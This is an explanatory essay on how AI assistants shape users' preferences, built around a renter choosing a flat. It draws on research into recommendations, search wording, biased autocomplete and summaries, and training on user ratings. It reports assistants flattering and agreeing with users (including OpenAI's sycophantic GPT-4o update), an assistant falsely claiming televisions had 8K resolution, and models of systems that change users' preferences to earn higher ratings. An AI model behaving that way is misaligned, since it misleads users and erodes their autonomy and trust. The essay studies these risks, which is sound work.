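Another reply is that most choices aren't worth the thought. A person who lets an assistant pick her washing-up liquid can spend the time on something she cares about. This seems plainly right for any one purchase of that kind. It is less convincing for films, books or music, where each choice is trivial but a few hundred of them make up much of a person's taste. It also doesn't apply to choosing a flat, which is worth the thought.

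The most promising reply is that talking to an assistant can help people put vague wants into words. The sweater study supports this, because the examples and explanations usually led people to an answer. A good assistant might ask the renter whether she is home during the day, show her a bright flat and a dark one, and let her react.

The assistants that Saracay and colleagues tested weren't good at helping simulated shoppers work out what they wanted. In the benchmark, an assistant talks to a shopper for up to five turns and recommends five items, and the shopper picks one. The shopper starts out knowing only a few of its preferences and can form others only after a suitable question, example or explanation. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received all the preferences at the start, it found the right item 94.3% of the time. When it had to help the shopper work them out, the shopper ended up with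 the right item 27.6% of the time. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% in any of the three product categories.

Some of these failures came from asking too many questions. GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine, and questions about a feature don't help a shopper who has never thought about it. The researchers built the simulated shoppers to behave this way, so the scores measure how well the models handle such customers, not how common they are in real life. Newer models may do better.

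An assistant that did this well would have a good deal of influence. Slovic describes an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean about doctors who lay out the options and leave the decision to the patient. If patients construct their preferences during that conversation, the doctor helps form those preferences, intentionally or not. MacLean thought doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, which takes more discussion than handing over information. The same would apply to an assistant that chooses which two flats to show the renter first.

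### What studies of AI recommendations have measured

There is very little direct evidence on whether AI recommendations make people less sure of what they want, make their preferences less stable or make them more like one another. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the last of these. For each of 1,000 Facebook users, the researchers had GPT-4o repeatedly choose between two pages that the user already followed. One version had no information about the user, and the other had a profile based on the user's age, gender, interests and posts. For comparison, the researchers also picked one page from each pair at random.

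Both versions favoured popular pages, the generic one by 0.21 standard deviations and the personalized one by 0.08. The personalized version narrowed the range of topics more, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with 0.21. It apparently inferred what sort of person the user was and kept choosing things for that sort of person.

In a second study, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150, and AI agents picked from the same catalogue. The generic agent's picks were far more mainstream than people's. The personalized agent's picks were less mainstream than people's, but again covered a narrower range than the generic agent's. So whether AI makes choices more alike depends a lot on which agent chooses.

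These results cover what the agents picked. Nobody had to live with the picks, so the studies can't show that anyone came to want different things. The second study did include one test of influence on people. Some participants saw the catalogue sorted by ChatGPT and others saw it in random order, and their choices hardly differed. That is mildly reassuring, but everyone could still see all 150 items, whereas a direct answer would have shown them one or a few.

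The closest evidence on certainty is the career trial by Soh and colleagues, in which people were less committed to their career plans after talking with an AI agent than after journaling. Neither activity is much like getting a direct answer.

Confident claims about whether direct answers leave preferences vague are mostly guesswork, because no one has run the experiment that would test them, though it wouldn't be hard. Researchers could randomly give people who are looking for a flat either one recommendation or a page of listings, and ask them before, just after and a month later how much they care about light and commuting. If direct answers leave preferences vague, the people given one recommendation should change their answers more, and those answers should fit less well with the trade-offs they say they would accept.

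### Adapting to few options and adapting to an adviser

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which are wants that people unknowingly adjust to fit what they can get. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who similarly argue that when unequal power has shaped what people want from work or how far they stand up for themselves, their stated preferences aren't a reliable guide to what would be good for them.

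The fox changed its mind about the grapes without noticing why. Elster distinguished this from deliberately learning to want less, which can be sensible. Slovic quotes the Talmud's definition of a rich person, "One who is content with his portion."

Suppose the renter could spend only 700 a month, and every flat at that price was a basement. She might come to believe that she had never cared much about light. This would be an adaptive preference in Elster's sense. Showing her more listings wouldn't help, because she couldn't afford them. She would need more money or more housing in the city.

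If she has her 1,200 again but her assistant mentions only flats near the station, most of them dark, she might again stop thinking about light, even though there are bright flats she could rent. An afternoon of viewings might change her mind. She also differs from the fox in that she doesn't know what she is missing, so she has no disappointment to talk herself out of. She is more like the people in the fruit experiment, who undervalued whatever they hadn't tried.

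In both cases she may say she is happy with her flat, so a satisfaction survey wouldn't distinguish them. Showing her a bright flat at a rent she can afford would be more informative. If she wants it at once, her contentment depended on not having seen it. If she still prefers Mill Lane, the assistant may have been right about her, but she may also have grown attached to it after a year there.

Advice could eventually reduce the real options as well. If most renters took the flat an assistant recommended, and assistants favoured new kitchens over large windows, landlords would have reason to spend on kitchens. Bright flats would become scarcer, and later renters would adapt their preferences to a shortage that more searching could not fix.

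## How an answer shapes a choice without anyone intending it

An assistant could favour new kitchens over large windows even if nobody designed it to, perhaps because the listings it learned from mention kitchens more often. This would be an unintended influence, a regular effect on people's beliefs, preferences or choices that nobody aimed for.

Unintended influence is hard to study because, in many experiments on AI and opinion, researchers tell a model to take one side so that any effect is easier to detect. These experiments show that a slanted answer can change people's views, but not how slanted ordinary answers are. Researchers have to test ordinary answers to learn what effect they have when nobody slants them on purpose.

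### How the user words the question

Suppose the renter wants to know what Mill Lane is like at night. If a friend has told her it is quiet, she may type "Is Mill Lane quiet?" If a friend has told her it is noisy, she may type "Mill Lane noise problems", which is more likely to turn up complaints. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, argue that people often word searches to fit what they already believe. Search tools then look for the closest match, so the results tend to support that belief. Leung and Urminsky tested this idea in 21 studies with 9,906 people.

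In six of the studies, researchers randomly assigned people to one of two opposite Google searches, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Nobody altered the results. Afterwards, people who had searched "nuclear energy is good" viewed it more favourably than those who had searched the opposite, by 1.39 standard deviations. On the other five topics, the gap ranged from 0.29 to 1.08. The search phrase alone might have influenced people's beliefs, so the researchers showed another 251 people identical results under different phrases. Beliefs about caffeine didn't differ between phrases, which suggests that the results had caused the gaps.

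Answers from ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, had much the same effect. Opposite questions about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy left people about half a standard deviation apart on each topic. (For caffeine, the paper gives a gap of only 0.1 but also calls it highly significant. With fewer than 200 people per topic, one of those must be a mistake.)

In Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), Urminsky says that ChatGPT tended to give a few detailed paragraphs on what the user had asked about, then mention the other side in a caveat at the end, and that the caveat wasn't enough.

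The wording of a search can also affect what people do. Leung and Urminsky had 346 students in the Netherlands look up either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then choose an energy drink to take home. Fifty-two percent of those who looked up the benefits chose the caffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who looked up the risks.

All of these people saw ordinary results, but the researchers had chosen the search terms and made them as one-sided as possible. People who choose their own search terms are usually more even-handed. Across the six topics, a rater judged that 9% to 34% of people's own search terms leaned one way or the other. The correlation between people's beliefs and the slant of their search terms was weak, at 0.13 to 0.24. It rose to 0.34 when people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of that group said they were trying to confirm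 what they already thought, so most of the slant was probably unintentional.

The best evidence on everyday searching comes from an experiment in which 751 people rated caffeine's health effects before and after a Google search, using either their own search terms or a balanced phrase. Among those who used their own terms, each extra point in the rating before the search predicted 0.64 extra points after it, compared with 0.55 among those who used the balanced phrase. People's own wording therefore helped preserve their beliefs, but most of what they believed also survived a balanced search. The slant of the search terms accounted for only an estimated 0.045 of the 0.64. Wording can matter a great deal when people ask opposite questions, but they seldom did on this topic.

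According to Columbia Business School, the order, framing and labels in a prompt can also change ChatGPT's answer, and telling it that the order doesn't matter does little to help. Combining the answers to several differently worded prompts works much better, but few people looking for a flat will do that.

Some systems reword a user's question before searching. Leung and Urminsky found that Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing turned "nuclear energy is good" into a search for the pros and cons of nuclear energy. Urminsky says the effect disappeared on topics where Bing did this, though Bing didn't do it consistently and the effect remained for caffeine. Google's query fan-out, which splits one request into several searches, could broaden a one-sided question in the same way, but it could also produce several searches with the same slant.

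### What the assistant asks in return

An assistant that asks questions should depend less on how the user words their first question. An MIT study of 16 million chatbot answers about elections found that models can be sensitive to steering by the user (reported in Fortune, 2025). Cen, one of the researchers, suggested that a chatbot might do better to start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation shape what follows.

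Assistants often ask clarifying questions. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search, three times each. Among responses that named a product, 82% from ChatGPT also included a clarifying question, as did 94% from Gemini and 97% from Google's AI Overviews. A user who got one of these responses could easily take the recommended product and ignore the question.

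If she does answer, the choice of question can affect which option she ends up with. Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026) show this with a mathematical model in *Controlling the Conversation*. An assistant divides the options into groups and asks the user which group she prefers. She doesn't know what each option is worth to her, but she can tell what each group is worth on average, so she picks the group with the higher average. The assistant then divides that group and asks again, until one option is left.

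Suppose there are four flats, and this is what each would be worth to the renter out of 10 if she knew all about it:

| Flat | Location | Balcony | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Lane | Near work | No | 8 |
| Above a bar | Near work | Yes | 6 |
| Two stops further out | Further out | Yes | 9 |
| Basement | Further out | No | 2 |

If the assistant asks about location first, she picks the flats near work, which average 7, compared with 5.5 for the others. It then asks about a balcony, and she ends up on Mill Lane. If it asks about a balcony first, she picks the flats that have one, which average 7.5, compared with 5 for those without. It then asks about location, and she ends up two stops further out, in the flat she would like best.

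She answers honestly both times, and her tastes are the same. She has no reason to suspect that anything went wrong. Banchio and colleagues prove that a user in their model never wishes she had picked a different group earlier. In this example, the flats near work looked better than the others when she picked them, and Mill Lane then turned out to be better than that group's average.

The assistant can only lead her to a flat worth at least 6.25, the average of all four, so it could never get her to take the basement. Within that limit, a single question is enough. If the assistant asks, "Mill Lane, or something else?", she accepts Mill Lane, because it is worth 8 and the other three average 5.67. If it had started with the flat two stops further out, she would have accepted that instead.

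Banchio and colleagues' main result concerns a company that earns more from some options than others and doesn't know what the user wants. If it always recommends the options in the same order, it will earn almost nothing from users with certain tastes, compared with what it could have earned. It can guard against this by choosing the first recommendation at random, with the odds tilted towards the profitable options. With n options, it can then expect to earn at least 1/(n − 1) of the most it could have earned from a user if it had known her tastes, which is a third with four flats and an eleventh with twelve.

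The fraction comes from the company's worst case, in which a renter loves the least profitable flat and would accept just one other, but only if the assistant names it first. That other flat could be any of the remaining n − 1. If they are all about equally profitable, the company can only guess which one it is, with a 1 in n − 1 chance of being right.

In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio compares a fixed order to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first. Some diners follow his recommendation and others ignore it. Varying the order helps the restaurant, but the guarantee does nothing for the diner. If the renter's first recommendation is random, whether she gets the flat worth 8 or the one worth 9 depends on chance.

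The assistant's questions affect the renter's choice even if the company doesn't profit from the outcome, because the assistant still has to ask about something first. If it starts with location because most renters mention location, this renter ends up on Mill Lane, just as she would if someone had been paid to send her there.

The model comes with no data on users, so how often this happens to real people is unknown. It also assumes that the user starts out knowing nothing and never looks more than one step ahead. A renter who had already looked through the listings could reply, "Near work, unless there's something with a balcony a bit further out," and the order of the questions would matter much less.

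### Which options the answer leaves out

In the model, a company that can hide options should show the user only the option that earns it the most, if she knows nothing about the hidden ones and won't leave. An assistant with no motive to hide options also leaves out nearly all of them, because it has room to name only a few.

*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "generated set" for the few options a model names. Someone decides what goes on a supermarket shelf, but nobody picks the names in a generated set, which the model produces from patterns in its training text.

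Malthouse and colleagues told six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that they were looking for a cordless drill, a hiking jacket, a coffee maker, cat food or a boat cruise, and asked for up to five brands. They repeated each request 40 times per model, which produced 1,200 lists. All 240 lists for cordless drills consisted of DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi. Craftsman and Black+Decker never appeared. L.L.Bean was never listed for jackets, and neither Braun nor Philips was listed for coffee makers.

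The models didn't simply recommend the best-known brands. Disney's cruises were much more familiar to consumers than Viking's, but the models often named Viking and almost never named Disney. For drills and jackets, they tended to recommend expensive brands. A brand's Google search volume was the best predictor of how prominently the models recommended it, though this is a correlation and the researchers don't claim to know the cause.

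Telling the models more about the shopper helped a little. Malthouse and colleagues wrote 20 descriptions of people who needed a drill and 20 of people who needed a jacket, including a teacher who wanted something tough and affordable for school trips. Craftsman then appeared in 35.4% of the drill lists, and L.L.Bean in 5.4% of the jacket lists. When the researchers used phrases from the brands' marketing, the figures rose to 81.3% for Craftsman and 88.5% for L.L.Bean. The models could name these brands, but mostly for shoppers who already knew how to describe what the brands sell. Similarly, a renter who has never thought about balconies won't know to mention them.

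Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found much less consistency. When they repeated a question, only 18% of the different products named across two ChatGPT answers appeared in both. The figure was 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. If every answer had named five products, two ChatGPT answers would have shared one or two. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

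Differences in method help reconcile these results. Malthouse and colleagues counted brands, which vary less than individual products. They also used the connection meant for software developers, with web search turned off, whereas Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used the websites that shoppers see. Even with web search turned on, the two routes can give quite different answers. When asked the same question at almost the same moment, ChatGPT's website and its developer connection shared only 12% of their source websites. So shoppers may not be getting those identical lists of drills.

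Both audits used ordinary answers, so they are good evidence that these leave out a lot. But neither measured what people bought, so they can't show how much the omissions change people's choices.

A short list isn't necessarily bad for the user. In the stopping model, where each inspection subtracts 0.02 from the renter's payoff, the best of twelve random flats is worth 0.92 on average and the best of four is worth 0.80. If she inspects every flat on the list, she ends up with 0.68 from twelve and 0.72 from four, so she does slightly better with the short list even though the assistant picked it at random. A short list becomes a problem when it regularly omits the sort of flat she would like best, as the models omitted L.L.Bean for people who would have liked it.

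### Where the summary appears and what it emphasizes

Emphasis can matter even when nothing is missing from the page. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had the same mix of twelve results: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. One group saw only these results. The others also saw an AI summary, at the top or in the middle of the page, that covered either the benefits or the harms.

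The summaries drew only on the headlines and extracts already on the page, so they added no information. They still moved people's attitudes in the direction the summary leaned, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, or just under 0.4 points on a six-point scale. Summaries about harms also had a slightly smaller effect on what people intended to do and which policies they supported. Summaries about benefits had no clear effect on either.

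Placement mattered less than whether there was a summary at all. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes but not on intentions or support for policies. When the researchers tested the two kinds of summary separately, placement had a statistically significant effect on attitudes only for summaries about harms. Agarwal and Sen found that placement mattered more, with summaries reducing clicks only when they were at the top. The two results are compatible, because a summary in the middle of a page may come too late to stop someone clicking on a result but still affect what she thinks.

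Summaries about benefits had more effect on people who said they knew little about the topic. If that carries over to housing, a newcomer to a city would be easier to sway than someone who has rented there for years. But the researchers asked about familiarity only after people had seen the page, and a one-sided summary could have changed how much people felt they knew.

Xu, Dash and colleagues told GPT-4o to emphasize only the benefits or only the harms in these summaries, whereas an ordinary summary of raw milk would probably cover both. The experiment shows that emphasis alone can change attitudes, even with all the contrary evidence on the same page. It doesn't show how often real summaries are that one-sided. People also couldn't click on any of the results, so they couldn't look into a claim they doubted.

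Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues found in their British study that slanted answers don't always work, either. Their participants judged whether political statements were true or false, while Xu, Dash and colleagues asked whether things like drinking raw milk were good or bad, wise or foolish. It may be easier to shift an overall verdict than a belief about a fact. If so, an assistant that dwells on the renovation could make the renter like Mill Lane more without changing her mind about how dark it is.

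Ordinary answers vary in emphasis, sometimes for no apparent reason. In an audit, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT called a product the best in 73% of the answers that named one. They also asked each system the same questions three times. For 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on the system, it called something the best in some answers but not in others. Two shoppers who type the same words can therefore get different advice, with one told there is a clear winner and the other given a list of reasonable options.

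### Words suggested while a person is writing

The renter might next write to her sister about what she is looking for. She types "I'd like somewhere", and the assistant suggests "modern and close to work". She can press one key to accept the suggestion or keep typing.

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two autocomplete experiments that the information scientist Mor Naaman and his team published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. People wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote alone, and others used an AI assistant that the researchers had told to favour one side. If someone began with "In my view", the assistant might finish the sentence with an argument that the death penalty violates the US constitution.

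Afterwards, people who had seen the suggestions were almost half a point closer, on a scale from 1 to 5, to the AI's side than people who had written alone. This was true even of those who hadn't accepted any of the suggestions. About three quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Naaman told Scientific American that the researchers had tried warning people about the bias, before and after they wrote, and that "nothing helped".

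People who rejected every suggestion chose to do so, which makes them hard to compare fairly with anyone else. But they probably rejected the suggestions because they disagreed with them, so we would expect them to end up further from the AI's side than average. They ended up closer, which makes the result more convincing.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the study with 2,582 participants, found that suggestions had a stronger effect when they appeared during writing than when people read similar ones as plain text. Bringing an argument to mind, which a suggestion does whether or not one uses it, therefore can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps people were still forming their opinions while writing, just as Slovic thinks they form preferences while choosing, so a suggestion halfway through a sentence could influence the opinion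 they reached.

The researchers measured opinions straight after the writing, so it isn't clear how long the change lasts. They also slanted every suggestion, so the experiments don't show whether an ordinary assistant leans one way on the death penalty and the other way on standardized tests, or hardly leans at all. They do show that users probably wouldn't notice if a popular model had a lean. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help.

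### One voice in place of several

When the renter read the forum thread, she saw that one tenant hated the agency and another thought it was fine, so she knew the question was open. An assistant that has read the same thread might tell her, "Reviews of the agency are mixed," or recommend a different agency. Either way, she doesn't see who disagreed or why.

People worried about this before ChatGPT. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee et al., 2022) named the influence of the answers that personal assistants and search engines return. It followed up a 2015 study in which biased search results shifted people's voting preferences, by up to 80% in some demographic groups. Like the raw milk summaries, the 2015 study shows the effect a deliberate slant can have.

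Sharma, Liao and Xiao came closer to ordinary use in 2024 by comparing conventional search with a chatbot that searched for information, though the models of that time are now very old. People asked more one-sided questions when they used the chatbot, and the bias grew when the researchers gave it an opinion that matched the user's. The first finding is more relevant here because it didn't depend on giving the chatbot an opinion. It also means that relying on a single source of answers may make the problem of wording worse, since people who get one-sided answers to one-sided questions may go on to ask more of them.

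Leung and Urminsky tested whether a chatbot could avoid this by giving broader answers. They had 793 people ask about the effect of age on mental abilities. One version of the chatbot was told to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other to cover several perspectives. Both gave answers of about 250 words. People who got the broader answers ended up with views of ageing that were 0.58 points more positive (about 0.4 standard deviations). They found their answers as useful and relevant as the other group found theirs.

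This may be the best evidence on what an ordinary answer does, because nobody told either version which side to take. A plain request for the most relevant answer was enough to leave people with a noticeably different opinion than a broader answer would have. We can't tell whether the broader answer left them better informed, because the researchers didn't check either group's beliefs against the evidence on ageing. Both groups also got a single answer in one voice. To test directly whether that matters, researchers could give everyone the same arguments, either combined in one answer or as separate statements from people who disagree.

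Some systems word their recommendations more confidently than others. In Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' audit, 79% of ChatGPT's answers that named a product expressed a preference in the first person, such as "my pick would be", compared with 7% of Gemini's and 2% of AI Overviews'. When the researchers asked which phone has the best camera, AI Overviews described the Oppo Find X9 Ultra as widely considered the best, while ChatGPT picked the iPhone 17 Pro Max.

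AI systems still disagree a lot, but a person has to ask two of them to see it. For the same question, ChatGPT and Gemini shared on average only 5.4% of their source websites, and about three quarters of the time they shared none. Someone who asks only ChatGPT gets a confident recommendation and no hint that another system would have recommended something else from entirely different sources. Nobody has shown how much the confident phrasing itself affects what people buy, because the audit recorded only the answers.

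Relying on a single assistant may do less harm than this suggests if it moves people roughly where balanced discussion would have, as the chatbots in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment did. But models also seem to tend to agree with whoever is asking. A March 2026 study in *Science*, described in The Transmitter, tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than human respondents did. If the renter says she is leaning towards Mill Lane, a friend might ask about the light, while an assistant is more likely to call it a great choice. She would then hear her own opinion repeated by something that appears to have looked into the matter. Participants often described the most agreeable models as "objective" or "fair", and they trusted these models more and were more likely to use them again.

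## What happens when a system is trained on approval it helps to produce

Developers train assistants partly on what people approve of, which may help explain why assistants agree with people so often. If the renter's assistant calls Mill Lane a great choice, she may well give the reply a thumbs-up, and ratings like hers can shape what the next version tells other renters. The rating should measure how good the reply was, but the reply also affects the rating, because it can change what she believes about the flat and even what she wants from an assistant.

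### How ratings shape an assistant

Training on ratings, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually has three stages, which Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) outline in *RLHS*. First, the developer trains a language model on examples of good replies. Next, people rate the model's replies or pick the better of two, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their judgements. Finally, the first model writes many more replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

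The raters have traditionally been paid annotators who followed written guidelines, but developers can also use reactions from ordinary users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with its chatbot, Meta AI. Users could put a heart on a reply, and about one reply in 1,000 got one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts. They then trained three versions of the chatbot to score highly on helpfulness and safety. Predicted hearts counted for nothing in training the first version, a little in the second and more in the third.

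Meta randomly assigned real users to the three versions. Users gave 9.7% more hearts to the version with a little weight on hearts than to the one that ignored them, and 28% more to the version with the most weight. If the starting rate was near the average, a 28% increase is from about 10 hearts per 10,000 replies to about 13. The replies became more "bubbly", and their scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Too much weight on hearts also produced sign-offs like "Bye! Sending Love!", which attract hearts but don't help the user.

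On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward.

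### What an immediate rating leaves out

When the renter rates the Mill Lane recommendation, she knows about only one flat. If she had gone through a dozen listings first, she might have seen the balcony and rated the same recommendation much lower. The company can't collect that second rating, because she stopped looking when she got the answer. Asking her again in a year wouldn't produce it either, because she still won't know what else she could have rented, even though she will know what living on Mill Lane is like.

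A rating given later can at least reflect whether an answer turned out to be false. Liang and colleagues trained two shopping assistants on ratings from simulated customers. One learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the customer saw a simulated outcome of the purchase. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one assistant or the other. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to rely on the assistant to find out which products met it.

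| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after shopping (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product met the requirement | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret, based on whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would not have known that one assistant was much worse. In one example, the assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

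This experiment had a clear right answer because the researchers told people what to want, whereas the renter has no such instructions. The assistant may change her mind about what matters to her, and if it does, it isn't obvious that her later rating is the better one.

Instead of asking for ratings, companies could look at whether people keep using an assistant. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. But they warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users return, are harder to predict from individual replies. Returning is also an odd measure of success for a flat search, since a renter who has found a flat she likes has no reason to come back.

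### When the system can change the user's preferences

Computer scientists often describe a series of choices as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of situations, the actions available in each, the chance that an action leads to each next situation, and a reward function that scores what happens. The system looks for the way of acting that earns the highest total score. In the usual version, the reward function never changes.

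*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) allows the way a user scores things to change. Her scores depend on her state of mind, written θ, which includes her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences. The paper treats θ as part of the situation, so an AI system's actions can change θ as well as the world. The model leaves open whether the preferences a person starts with can be mistaken.

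Suppose the renter asks her assistant to help her choose a neighbourhood, then a flat, then a removal firm. Each time, it can either compare several options or give an answer by naming one. At first, she rates comparisons 6 and answers 4. Receiving one answer permanently changes her ratings to 9 for answers and 2 for comparisons. She rates each reply by the preferences she had when she asked for it.

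| | Always comparing | Always answering |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings she gives at the time | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 4 + 9 + 9 = 22 |
| All three rounds by her first preferences | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 |
| All three rounds by her later preferences | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 |

A system that maximizes her ratings will always answer. It loses two points in the first round and gains three in each of the others. No mixture of comparisons and answers scores higher. For example, a system that compares once and then switches to answers gets 6 + 4 + 9 = 19.

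This is the worst thing the assistant could have done, judged by the preferences she started with. But if asked at the end, she will say she's glad it gave her answers, and she's right by her later preferences, which favor answers by 27 to 6. If it had always compared, she would have been glad of that too, because she would have kept her first preferences, which favor comparing by 18 to 12. She would endorse either path, so we can't use her endorsement to judge which was better.

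The ratings alone can't show whether her first preferences should decide the matter. Suppose the choice is between reading books in translation, which she rates 6, and reading them in French, which she rates 4 because it is hard work. After one French novel, she rates French 9 and translations 2. These are the same numbers as before, but most people would say that the assistant had done her a favour. Carroll and colleagues say the same of their own examples, where changing the story but not the mathematics can make the influence look welcome instead of sinister.

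Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result about users whose preferences can change only once, and permanently. If the average rating after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that maximizes ratings over a long enough period will cause the change. They assume that nothing happens by chance. In the example here, the averages are 9 and 6, and two rounds are enough, since answering twice earns 13 and comparing twice earns 12.

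### Whose ratings the training counts

Every training method has to use somebody's preferences at some moment, even if its designers never thought of it that way. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, four of which roughly match common training methods.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Where something similar occurs | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the user has in each round | Recommender systems that maximize total engagement | Answers, 22 to 18 |
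| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Training on ratings of whole replies or conversations | Answers, 27 to 18 |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | Learning what she wants, then pursuing it over a long interaction | Comparisons, 18 to 12 |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, for the next reply only | Training a chatbot one reply at a time | Comparisons, 6 to 4 |

Ordinary training on human ratings can be either final or myopic reward, depending on what counts as a step. If each word is a step, the reward is final, because the rater judges the whole reply after it has affected her. If each reply is a step, the reward is myopic, because training ignores everything after the next reply. Neither category fits closely, because the raters are often paid annotators judging someone else's conversation.

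The two objectives that favor comparisons in this example also have problems. Initial reward can hold people to preferences they no longer have. If the company records the renter's preferences after an earlier assistant has made her like answers, it will keep giving her answers even if she later changes her mind. Initial reward can also push people into lives they dislike. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to become one, and he will hate being a poet.

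Myopic reward protects the renter only because the first answer happens to get a low rating. But with clickbait, a reader enjoys the headline now and trusts the site less afterwards, so a system that looks only one step ahead will keep serving it. Looking further ahead can fix clickbait but rewards other kinds of influence, so Carroll and colleagues conclude that no time span is safe in general.

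They also propose a much more cautious rule: the system should never do worse than inaction by any preferences the user has or could come to have. This rule often forbids everything except doing nothing. Suppose that each round in which the assistant leaves the renter alone is worth 5 by her first preferences and 6 by her later ones, when she finds a comparison more annoying than no help. Over three rounds, doing nothing then scores 15 by her first preferences and 18 by her later ones.

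- Always answering scores 12 by her first preferences, which is less than 15.
- Always comparing scores 6 by her later preferences, which is less than 18.
- One answer and two comparisons score 16 by her first preferences but only 13 by her later ones.
- Two answers and one comparison score 20 by her later preferences but only 14 by her first ones.

Every option fails, so the assistant has to stay silent. The veto on comparisons is especially strange because it rests on preferences that she will never have unless the assistant gives them to her. The rule does allow some help. In one of the paper's examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and would regard staying stuck as the worst outcome whatever happened, so the assistant may encourage either career. But in three of the five main examples that Carroll and colleagues compare, the rule recommends doing nothing.

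### Constructive alignment

Kanwal and Tran think this rule is too conservative, because a system can always satisfy it by doing nothing, and in practice the rule would probably often lead to that. They think influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and propose governing it through what they call constructive alignment. Under this approach, the system should try to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within limits on how it may change her.

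One limit is on how much a person's preferences may conflict. Kanwal and Tran divide these preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of someone's identity, and values. At each step, the designers measure how strongly these layers favour different actions, and the total disagreement over time must stay below a set amount. For example, a person might work longer hours to support her family until the hours interfere with family life. An assistant should help her reconcile the two.

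The ratings in the three-round example don't distinguish between layers, so coherence can't settle the example without more information. Suppose the renter also sees herself as someone who makes up her own mind about big decisions. An assistant that gives her a taste for ready-made answers creates a short-term want that conflicts with that commitment, which counts against always answering. But if the commitment fades as she gets used to answers, the conflict disappears and the coherence measure improves, so a system could meet this limit by eroding the commitments that conflict with the wants it creates.

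Another limit concerns later endorsement. Write τ for everything that happened and θ_T for the person's preferences at the end. D(τ; θ_T) measures how dissatisfied she is with τ by those final preferences, and it is high if she would prefer some readily available alternative. The constraint is

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where ε is the amount of dissatisfaction that the designers will tolerate.

To test this on the example, let D be the difference between the score of what happened and the best score available, both judged by her final preferences. If the assistant always answers, she scores the path at 27 and no other path scores higher, so D is 0. If it always compares, she scores the path at 18 and again no other path scores higher, so D is also 0. Both paths pass even if the designers tolerate no dissatisfaction.

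The constraint does reject some paths. If the assistant answers once and then goes back to comparisons, the renter ends up with her later preferences and scores the path at 9 + 2 + 2 = 13, which is 14 short of the best, so the path fails. An assistant that changes her preferences and keeps giving answers still passes. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result depends on when the designers ask, and they suggest checking endorsement over a longer window. That would help here only if the window included her view before the first answer, but such a window would also count her early dislike of French novels against an assistant that taught her to enjoy them.

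Their limit on the size and speed of preference change does separate the two paths, because answering transforms the renter's preferences while comparing leaves them unchanged. But the size of a change depends on the baseline the designers choose. Kanwal and Tran say that for education, the right baseline may be a human tutor instead of no intervention, which would allow the French novels. For a flat search, someone might propose a letting agent who always shows clients one flat as the baseline, and the limit might then allow always answering too.

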